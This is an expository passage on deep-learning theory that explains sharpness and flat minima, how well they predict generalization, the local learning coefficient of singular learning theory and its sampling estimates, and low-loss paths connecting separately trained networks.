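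Nonlinear changes of coordinates also affect sharpness. Suppose a program stores the cube root of a parameter. This multiplies the curvature at a minimum by 9 if the parameter is 1 there, but by 144 if it is 8. The sharper of two minima can therefore become the flatter one, even though the network still computes the same function at each. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, found that several scale-invariant measures fail under such nonlinear changes. Their alternative uses the Fisher information matrix to measure a parameter change by how much it alters the network's predicted probabilities, so the measured sharpness is the same in any smooth coordinates. In their experiments, adding this measure to the training loss as a penalty improved generalization.

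PAC-Bayes bounds give a theoretical answer for a network drawn at random from a distribution over parameters. The bound is tighter if this distribution stays close to a prior chosen before training. Flat minima help because the distribution can spread out around them without raising the loss much. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) splits the distance from the prior exactly into two parts. For the two-parameter network, one part concerns the value of the product ab, and the other concerns where the parameters lie on the curve of points with that product. Only the product affects predictions, and the second part can always be removed without changing them. The remaining part cannot depend on rescaling, but it describes the network's behavior, not the width of the basin around a particular solution.

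The definition can be repaired, but researchers still have to check by experiment whether the resulting measure predicts test error.

### Evidence from large comparisons

For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalization. Measures of sharpness were among the best, a result that *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites in defense of the link between sharpness and generalization.

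However, these results were averages, which hid failures under some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reexamined 24 measures derived from that study, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations on two small-image datasets. Each measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher test error, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the flatter one always has the higher error. Within each group, they compared only models with the same architecture and training set:

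| Models | What varied | Relation between sharpness and test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures | Settings for further training on ImageNet | Little relation on ImageNet; negative on unusual kinds of images |
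| 50 versions of BERT, a language model | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| 200 convolutional networks trained on small images | Learning rate, augmentation and other settings | Strong within groups with the same augmentation; 0.30 and −0.36 overall |
| 200 transformers trained on the same small images | The same settings | No strong positive relation; −0.68 without output normalization |

The BERT result is especially hard to reconcile with a general link between basin width and generalization. On one test of unusual sentences, the models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness did not distinguish the models with low error from those with high error.

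Learning rate explains part of the pattern. In these experiments, higher learning rates led to flatter solutions. A high learning rate can help a network that starts from random weights. But when CLIP trains further on ImageNet, a high learning rate damages features the model learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter versions do worse on unusual images. In both cases, sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, whose effect on generalization depends on the situation.

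A simple model shows why no single measure could work everywhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues give each input feature its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, so that the feature's coefficient is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling and normalized data, average sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sharpness of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, with 1 against 0.5. Average sharpness is the better guide to generalization when only a few features actually matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when all of them matter about equally. The right measure therefore depends on the data and can't be chosen from the shape of the minimum alone. Even the better measure had a correlation of only about 0.8 with generalization across 200 such models.

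### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to lower the highest loss near the current parameters instead of the loss at the parameters themselves. It often improves test accuracy, which *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* cites as evidence that flatness is useful.

But SAM changes more than sharpness. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) cites an earlier study of two-layer ReLU networks in which some flat minima generalized badly, while SAM could still find good solutions. The paper itself proves that SAM can generalize poorly even when the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and some choice of parameters fits all the data perfectly. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation often ended at sharper minima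 than networks trained without them, and that the sharper minima could generalize better. They also found in artificial classification tasks that a tighter boundary between classes can increase sharpness even when the classifier makes no mistakes on new data. SAM's success is therefore stronger evidence that the method works than that it works because of flatness.

### Basin size and the amount of data

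Most of these studies vary the training method, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) varied the amount of training data in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained the same type of network on a small dataset and on larger ones that contained it, then compared the solutions in the small dataset's loss landscape.

One study estimated the size of a basin by moving away from the solution along 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and recording the distance at which the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. In n dimensions, volume grows with the nth power of these distances. For a network with 10,000 parameters, distances only 1% longer mean a volume about 10⁴³ times as large, so the longest distance in the sample dominates the estimate. The method covers only the region that straight lines from the solution can reach before the loss passes the threshold, which keeps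 the estimate finite.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more accurate solutions were consistently sharper. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained on 0.1% of the data (60 images) reached a test accuracy of 67.5%, against 97.7% for networks trained on all 60,000. In the landscape of the 60 images, the less accurate networks had much larger basins, and random steps from them went further than any from the more accurate networks. The same happened on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where test accuracy was 19.7% with 0.1% of the data and 52.8% with all of it.

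More data shrinks nearly all basins. For the main MNIST network, the longest distance scaled roughly as the dataset size to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data cut it by about a third. The basins of poor solutions shrank faster, and a solution whose basin had been relatively small could end up with the largest. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is why training needs enough data to find good solutions, though whether basin volume determines where training ends is a separate question.

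When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labeled images instead of correctly labeled ones, the solutions also had small basins in the original landscape but generalized badly. When they held the dataset fixed, they found the familiar pattern that smaller batches and SAM led to larger basins and somewhat better accuracy. Flatness can therefore help to choose between solutions that different training methods find on the same data, even though adding data can lead to a better solution that is sharp in the smaller dataset's loss landscape.

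The results were less clear for two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With enough data, the basin found by training was sometimes smaller than those found with larger datasets, but the differences were similar to the variation between random seeds. In modular arithmetic, extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data greatly improved test accuracy while the basin steadily shrank. Fan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that networks become easier to compress during such extended training. If so, these results support the description-length argument but not the inference from short descriptions to flat minima.

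### What flatness does limit

The usual argument for flat minima assumes that the test loss is the training loss shifted slightly to one side. A shift of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.02 at a minimum with curvature 4, and by 1 at one with curvature 200. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that nothing justifies this assumption. In their schematic counterexample, the test loss is the training loss plus an irregular disturbance. If the disturbance adds 0.5 at the flat minimum and 0.1 at the sharp one, the flat minimum generalizes worse.

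Chen and colleagues prove that flatness limits how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Since the Hessian at zero squared loss comes only from the behavioral gradients, its trace is proportional to their average squared length. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so changing the input slightly has much the same effect as changing those weights. In the two-parameter network, the output abx changes at a rate of bx when a changes and at a rate of ab when x changes, so the second rate is a/x times the first.

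For a general network, this gives an upper bound on the average sensitivity to the input, equal to the product of the size of the first-layer weights, a factor for the size of the inputs, and the square root of the sharpness. Chen and colleagues describe low sensitivity as compression, because the network maps nearby inputs to outputs that are closer together. They prove a similar bound on how much the network expands or shrinks small volumes of inputs.

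The bound on sensitivity can be loose. Chen and colleagues define the loss as half the squared error, which makes the sharpness about 100 at both (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). For the input 1, the bound is about 100 at the first point and about 1 at the second, while the true sensitivity is 1 at both. In their experiments, a version that adds up the sensitivities to the inputs of all layers was more reliable. When an image network was trained, sharpness and sensitivity fell together once the loss was low. Across 181 pretrained image transformers, flatter models were generally less sensitive, but only after correcting for the sizes of weights and inputs. A few model families were exceptions.

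Sharpness correlated more closely with compression than with the gap between training and test performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benefit of compression depends on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Low sensitivity helps a language model ignore typing errors in a long document, but it can hurt when a small change in the question calls for a different answer.

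## How can basin volumes be compared when curvature vanishes?

The Hessian gives the volume of a basin only if the loss curves upward in every direction. Around such a minimum in n dimensions, the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to ε^(n/2) divided by the square root of the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A single zero eigenvalue makes that product zero, so the formula gives an infinite volume. Trained networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero, so their basins can instead be compared using Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which compares how fast the volumes shrink as ε approaches zero.

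Choose a minimum and a small ball around it that contains no setting with a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose excess loss, meaning their loss minus the loss at the minimum, is below ε. The ball keeps the volume finite even along an endless valley like the hyperbola ab = 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to this setting. As ε approaches zero,

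V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and log is the natural logarithm. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. (The λ in the weight-decay example was a different quantity.) With m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the parameters when the permitted error halves. This refines the description length that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used. The loss here is the average over all the data that the source could produce, not over one training set, so λ depends on the data distribution as well as the network.

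### Four small examples

| Excess loss | Volume where it is below ε | λ | m | Zero eigenvalues at the origin | Dimension of the set of minima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (w₁w₂)² | ε^(1/2) (4 + 2 log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The loss w² is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. For w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. Each direction with positive curvature contributes a width proportional to √ε, so the low-loss volume around an ordinary isolated minimum in n dimensions scales as ε^(n/2), which gives λ = n/2. The amount of curvature affects only the constant factor in the volume. Replacing w² with 100w² makes the interval ten times shorter at every ε but leaves λ at 1/2.

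The width along an exactly flat direction does not shrink with ε, so that direction adds nothing to λ. If the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in the r remaining directions, λ is r/2, so counting the flat directions is enough to find the exponent. For example, every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 has λ = 1/2, although the curvature differs from point to point.

The count fails for w⁴. The second derivative at 0 is zero, as it would be if the loss were constant, so the count predicts λ = 0 and a volume that never shrinks. The volume does shrink, but more slowly than for w². At ε = 0.0001, the interval for w⁴ has length 0.2, ten times the length for w². The dimension of the set of minima does not distinguish the two functions either, because each has a single minimum.

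The last function, (w₁w₂)², is the loss of the two-parameter network abx when its target is 0 instead of 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses it as the simplest example of a singular loss whose volume has a logarithm. The minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin. The volume in the table is the low-loss area inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. Both eigenvalues at the origin are zero, so the Hessian again gives the estimate λ = 0. The dimension of the set of minima gives the correct exponent, (2 − 1)/2, but not the logarithm. At ε = 0.0001, a single line of minima with loss w₁² would have an area of 0.04 in the same square. The cross has an area of about 0.22, nearly three times that of two separate lines. The earlier network abx + c, trained on equal labels, has the same kind of crossing and the same extra logarithm.

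Lau and colleagues also give Watanabe's general recipe for finding λ and m. It starts with a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯, and the volume element into a product of powers, u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ ⋯. Each coordinate that appears in the loss then gives a value of (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest value is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. For w⁴, k is 2 and h is 0, which gives 1/4. For w₁² + w₂², polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and the volume element into r dr dθ, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. For (w₁w₂)², both coordinates give 1/2, so m = 2. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them is intractable for most networks.

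Unlike sharpness, λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive limits, which can alter c but not the exponent. This answers the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues. Without the smoothness condition, λ can change. With the cube-root storage from the earlier example, the loss w² becomes v⁶, where v is the cube root of w, and λ at 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

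### From volume to probability

Bayesian learning does not settle on a single parameter setting. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings, and multiplies the prior density of each setting by the probability that the setting gives to the training data. Rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior. If L(θ) is the average negative log-probability per example, the d training examples together have probability exp(−dL(θ)). The posterior probability of a region is therefore proportional to

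Z = ∫ exp(−dL(θ)) φ(θ) dθ,

where φ is the prior and the integral runs over the region. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z, so a lower free energy means a higher probability.

To see how λ enters, let L* be the lowest loss in the region and K(θ) the excess loss. Taking the factor exp(−dL*) out of the integral leaves exp(−dK(θ)) inside. Settings with K far above 1/d contribute almost nothing, while those with K below 1/d contribute roughly their full volume. The remaining integral is therefore roughly V(1/d), which is proportional to d^(−λ) (log d)^(m − 1). Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

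F ≈ dL* + λ log d − (m − 1) log log d + a bounded term.

This outline skips the hardest part of the proof. The posterior uses the loss on a random training set, while V uses the average over all possible data. Watanabe proves that under certain technical conditions the difference adds only a random term that stays bounded as d grows. For an ordinary isolated minimum, the second term is (n/2) log d, which is the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. (Papers on singular learning theory usually write n for the number of examples and d for the number of parameters.)

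Suppose two regions have the same lowest loss and the same multiplicity, but their coefficients differ by 5. The posterior odds in favor of the region with the lower coefficient grow as d⁵, where d is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 10²⁰.

The bounded term can cancel even a factor this large. It includes the prior probability of each region and the curvature in the directions that are not flat. If the region with the lower λ has ten times the curvature of the other in 40 directions, it is narrower by a factor of √10 in each, and its volume is smaller by a factor of 10²⁰. In a network with millions of parameters, two regions could easily differ this much. As d grows with the network held fixed, d⁵ eventually exceeds any constant, but the formula does not show how much data that takes. A difference in multiplicity matters less, because raising m by one multiplies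 the volume by only about log d, or 9 for 10,000 examples.

A small difference in loss can also outweigh a difference in λ. At 10,000 examples, a loss only 0.0046 lower per example favors a region by a factor of e⁴⁶, or about 10²⁰. Since dL* grows faster than λ log d, the preferred region can change as data accumulate. If region A's λ is 5 higher than region B's and its loss is 0.01 lower, the two leading terms favor B up to about 4,200 examples and A afterward. Watanabe describes such reversals as phase transitions.

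The coefficient also predicts how well Bayesian learning generalizes, because the expected excess loss on new data is λ/d to leading order. With d = 10,000 examples, lowering λ by 5 reduces this loss by only 0.0005, even though it can change the posterior odds by a factor of 10²⁰.

A network with a low λ can still compute a complicated function. Lau and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the correct function, the solution w = 1 has λ = 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the excess loss near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. The low-loss volume is therefore far larger around the complicated function. Joar Skalse had argued that it is circular to explain a network's bias toward simple functions by its bias toward low λ. Lau and colleagues agree that further evidence is needed to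 link low λ to simplicity in real networks.

### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Since an exact calculation is rarely possible, Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when random noise disturbs a trained network. They sample parameters near the trained setting θ* with a probability density proportional to

exp(−dβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

The first term favors low loss, with a strength that depends on β, the inverse temperature. The second keeps the samples near θ*. The estimate is dβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at θ*.

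This works because, if V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss of samples drawn with probability density proportional to exp(−dβL) is λ/(dβ). With dβ = 100, the average is 0.005 for L = w² and 0.0025 for L = w⁴. Multiplying by 100 gives the correct values of λ, 1/2 and 1/4.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step is an SGD step plus a pull back toward θ* and Gaussian noise. After many steps, the loss should rise to a plateau and fluctuate around it. In their main tests, they discard the first 90% of the steps and average the loss over the rest.

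The step size has the largest effect on accuracy. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or cause the run to fail. Stopping while the loss is still rising also makes the estimate too low. A strong pull toward θ* can hide the shape of the landscape, but with a weak pull the sampler may move into a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. A negative estimate can also mean that θ* was not near a minimum. The Gaussian pull replaces the ball in the definition of λ, and Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two versions give the same coefficient under suitable conditions.

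In theory, the inverse temperature should have little effect on the estimate, because multiplying by dβ cancels it, but in practice the estimate changes. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) explains part of this dependence for language models. It breaks the data distribution down into patterns of different strengths and proves, under certain assumptions, that the estimate is insensitive to the weakest ones. The estimate therefore describes the landscape of a simplified data distribution, and the temperature sets how much detail is kept. This may also be why the method gives stable results for networks that are not exactly at a minimum.

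### Tests with known answers

Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, so each layer only multiplies by a matrix. The two-parameter network abx is the smallest example. Although such a network can compute only linear functions, its zero-loss set has complicated crossings. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the lowest λ among its solutions. The estimates followed this formula closely for hundreds of randomly generated networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters.

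Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a weakness in this test. Different solutions of the same network can have different coefficients λ, so Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound for the solution at which the sampler starts. They therefore constructed solutions whose λ they could calculate exactly, and compared five sampling methods.

Every method had some step size at which the average error was close to zero, but with plain SGLD many runs failed at those step sizes. Two methods that adapt the step size to each parameter, one based on the optimizer RMSProp and the other on Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked solutions by λ more accurately, which matters because most studies look at changes in λ and not at its absolute value. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but gave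 values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive methods gave values that were too high at typical solutions in these networks.

No theory guarantees these good results. Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate the standard conditions. The test also leaves out some kinds of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, λ always equals half the number of parameters minus half the dimension of the solution set around that point. The cross (w₁w₂)² follows this rule, but w⁴ does not, since its λ is 1/4 and the rule gives 1/2. Success on deep linear networks therefore does not show that the method would detect the slow growth of w⁴ in a large network.

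For ordinary networks, the true λ is unknown, so researchers can only compare estimates. When Lau and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was close to zero. As with the earlier experiments on sharpness, this does not show that lower λ caused the better accuracy.

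### Compression experiments

If λ measures how precisely a network's weights need to be specified, networks with a lower λ should be easier to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) derive a rough rule for this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. If we store each of the n weights on a grid with spacing h, each grid point represents a cell of volume about hⁿ. To keep the excess loss from rounding below ε, the cell should be no larger than V(ε). This takes about (λ/n) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors in V(ε).

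They also prove a more precise result about sending a whole dataset. The sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode d examples. Under the theory's assumptions, some code of this kind needs only about λ log d more than the shortest average length, with the same correction for multiplicity as in the free-energy formula.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at many stages of training. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They then compared this number with the estimated λ. Over the stages they included in the fits, the relationship was close to a straight line for each model (R² ≥ 0.98).

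This supports λ as a relative measure of compressibility, but the high R² makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The fits leave out some stages of training. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, so they would be correlated even if they were largely unrelated. Plotting the number of values against the training step instead of against λ gives similar curves.

The results for other kinds of compression were weaker. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the relation leveled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise to the weights gave roughly the expected pattern when the noise was proportional to each weight, but not when every weight received the same amount. Removing attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions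 in the text, gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

The absolute values of the estimates are harder to defend. They were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. If λ were 500 for the largest model, the rough rule would imply that each weight needs less than a ten-millionth of a bit at ε = 0.5, yet even rounding each weight to one of two values takes one bit per weight.

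The experiments are also far from the limit of small ε that defines λ. A rise of 0.5 in the loss cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40%, and the sampler may have moved further than that. Urdshals and colleagues set dβ to 30 because the theoretically recommended value gave unstable estimates. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 150 then means that the samples' loss averaged 5 higher than the trained model's. Urdshals and colleagues describe the values as unrealistic and compare λ only within a single model, with the same sampling settings throughout.

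### Bayesian theory and SGD

The main objection to using λ to explain ordinary training is that the free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning with unlimited data. Bayesian learning weighs every region by its posterior probability, whereas SGD follows a path from one starting point and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects, and Lau and colleagues say they only suspect it does. Urdshals and colleagues point to small networks in which SGD, like Bayesian learning, moves from regions with high loss and low λ to regions with lower loss and higher λ. This pattern has a developed theory only in the Bayesian case.

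A separate problem is that λ describes the volume only in the large-data limit. Consider the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term dominates close enough to 0, so λ is 1/2. But the first term is larger whenever |w| is above 0.01, and the loss at w = 0.01 is only 0.00000002. At any realistic tolerance, the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. Because the posterior after d examples depends on V(1/d), the true exponent would begin to matter in Bayesian learning only after roughly 50 million examples.

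In Watanabe's limit, the network stays the same size while the data grow, so examples eventually outnumber parameters. Cooper's theorem covers networks with more parameters than examples, where for generic labels the training loss curves upward in exactly d directions at every solution. An exponent defined from the training loss is therefore d/2 everywhere and cannot distinguish solutions. Any difference in volume comes from the constant c, which λ does not include. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating the local volume directly at a chosen tolerance. Experiments are still needed to determine whether training ends in large regions more often.

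Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to connect the theory to SGD by modeling late training as diffusion through a porous material. In an ordinary random walk, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. They found that SGD's distance grows more slowly than this late in training, which they attribute to degenerate regions that trap it. In their model, λ and the rate at which SGD spreads through the parameter settings it can reach determine a diffusion coefficient D. If training reaches a steady state within a region where D is roughly constant, the density of solutions is proportional to exp(−L/D), in suitable units. Raising this density to the power dD gives exp(−dL), the same factor as in the Bayesian posterior. SGD would then sample from a version of the posterior that also reflects how easily it can reach each setting.

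They tested this by training many identical small networks to separate two half-moon-shaped groups of points. SGD ended in one cluster of solutions more often than the posterior predicted. After the correction for D, the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (0 if they are identical). But D also depends on a length scale that the researchers chose by comparing the model's predictions with the SGD results, so the match is not an independent prediction. The theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and does not yet cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

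## Are separately trained solutions joined by paths of low loss?

Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end far apart in parameter space, and the loss is high halfway along the straight line between them. A curved path can often avoid this high loss. Researchers call a trained, low-loss solution a mode, and use the term mode connectivity when a continuous path of low loss joins two modes. Both modes then lie in the same connected basin at that level of loss.

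No zero-loss path joins the two branches of the hyperbola ab = 1, but adding a second hidden unit connects them. If its incoming weight is c and its outgoing weight is d, the network's output becomes (ab + cd)x, and the zero-loss set is ab + cd = 1. The old solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0). The path (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t) joins them as t goes from 0 to π, and the loss stays zero because cos² t + sin² t = 1. Halfway along, at (0, 0, 1, 1), the second unit produces the whole output, so the first unit's weights can pass through zero and change sign without raising the loss.

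The other two-unit solutions are connected too. If we write a = p + r and b = p − r, the one-unit condition becomes p² = 1 + r², which leaves two separate values of p for each r. If we also write c = q + s and d = q − s, the two-unit condition becomes p² + q² = 1 + r² + s². For each r and s, the possible pairs (p, q) form a circle, which is connected.

### Width, depth and a ReLU counterexample

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, prove that if every hidden layer of a linear network has more units than the smaller of the input and output dimensions, the region at or below any loss level is connected. With one input and one output, the theorem requires at least two units per hidden layer, so it covers ab + cd = 1 but not ab = 1.

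For networks with one hidden layer, the result also holds with weight decay. Adding λ(a² + b² + c² + d²) to the loss of the two-unit network, with λ between 0 and 1, leaves a circle of minima, where a = b, c = d and a² + c² = 1 − λ. The one-unit network has only two isolated minima under the same penalty. Freeman and Bruna could not extend the weight-decay result to deeper networks.

Adding layers without adding width has the opposite effect. With a third layer, the output is abcx, and the solutions of abc = 1 form four separate pieces, because either none or exactly two of the three weights are negative. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, can reduce the number of pieces. If it carries x past the first two weights, the output is c(ab + 1)x, and each pair (a, b) has exactly one solution for c, except where ab = −1, which has none. The curve ab = −1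 divides the plane of a and b into three regions, so the zero-loss set has three pieces.

Low-loss solutions of a ReLU network can be disconnected even when those of the corresponding linear network are not. Freeman and Bruna give an example with two inputs, two hidden units and data in two tight clusters. Swapping the hidden units turns one good solution into another. It also swaps the rows of the 2 × 2 matrix of incoming weights, which reverses the sign of the determinant. Every continuous path between the two solutions therefore passes through a point where the determinant is zero and the hidden units depend on only one direction in the input. The loss at that point is at least 1/2, although tighter clusters bring the loss at both solutions arbitrarily close to zero.

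Freeman and Bruna argue that for any ReLU architecture, some data distribution makes the solutions disconnected. Their argument assumes unlimited data spread over the whole input space, so it does not rule out connectivity guarantees for a finite training set. It also does not establish whether the solutions that training finds on real data are connected.

### Two search methods from 2018

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, search for a path by training a curve. They fix its ends at two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, and give it one adjustable point θ, which is itself a full set of network weights. The curve can be a chain of two straight segments that meet at θ, or a Bézier curve, φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, where t runs from 0 to 1. Each training step has three parts:

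1. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at those weights on a batch of training data.
3. Multiply the gradient by the weight of θ in the formula, which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bézier curve, and use the result to update θ.

The steps lower the average loss along the curve. On the hyperbola ab = 1, the loss along the straight line from (10, 1/10) to (1/10, 10) peaks at about 600. Two straight segments cannot follow the hyperbola exactly, but with a single bend at (0.5, 0.5), the loss along them peaks at about 0.56.

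The method also worked on image networks with millions of weights. The table gives results for VGG-16, a conventional convolutional network, and two ResNets, which have skip connections. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes instead of ten. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights.

| Network and data | Training loss of the endpoints | Highest on the straight line | Highest on the Bézier curve | Test error of the endpoints | Highest on the straight line | Highest on the Bézier curve |
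| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Wider networks were easier to connect. When Garipov and colleagues enlarged the fully connected layers of a small network, the highest loss on the curve between two solutions came closer to the loss at its endpoints, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between them.

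The networks along a curve differ from those at its ends by more than a rescaling of the weights. For ResNet-164, combining one endpoint's predictions with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve reduced test error as much as combining the two endpoints' predictions. Low-loss paths can therefore join networks that make different predictions on new data, and may join networks with different internal mechanisms.

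The low-loss curve between two solutions is not unique. Two chains between the same endpoints had bends 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional low-loss regions that connect many independently trained networks (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*).

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues independently reached a similar result in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), using a method from molecular physics called the Automated Nudged Elastic Band (AutoNEB). AutoNEB starts with a few intermediate networks, called pivots, spaced evenly along the straight line between two modes.

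1. Each pivot moves downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it does not slide along the chain away from the highest point.
2. The algorithm spaces the pivots evenly again after each step.
3. After one or two thousand steps, it checks the loss between neighboring pivots and inserts a new pivot wherever the loss is well above the interpolated level.
4. It repeats this for 14 cycles, lowering the learning rate along the way.

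According to Sun and colleagues, Draxler and colleagues try to lower the highest loss on the path, while Garipov and colleagues try to lower the average. The maximum is the better test of connectivity because a narrow peak can have little effect on the average. For example, a loss of 5 over 1% of the path adds only 0.05 to the average.

AutoNEB can get stuck on a path with an unnecessarily high peak loss. Draxler and colleagues therefore trained ten networks of each type and looked for detours through other networks. If the path from network A to network B peaks at a loss of 0.03 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.05, the route from A to C through B peaks at 0.05. It can replace a direct path from A to C that has a higher peak.

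After this selection, the average peak loss for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was 0.032, compared with 0.016 at the endpoints. For a 100-layer DenseNet, which has more skip connections, it was 0.0026, compared with 0.0005. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10. The barriers were larger on CIFAR-100, where the peak for ResNet-56 was 0.30 and the endpoints averaged 0.04. The loss therefore does rise along these paths, and "essentially no barriers" means that the rise is small compared with the loss before training.

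A small barrier does not show that a path of exactly zero loss exists. If the target of the two-parameter network is 0.01 instead of 1, the solutions of ab = 0.01 still form two separate branches, but the loss need not rise above 0.0001 on a path between them through the origin. An experimenter who counted any loss below 0.001 as low would call the branches connected. Cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so experiments that use it can only show that solutions are connected at a chosen tolerance.

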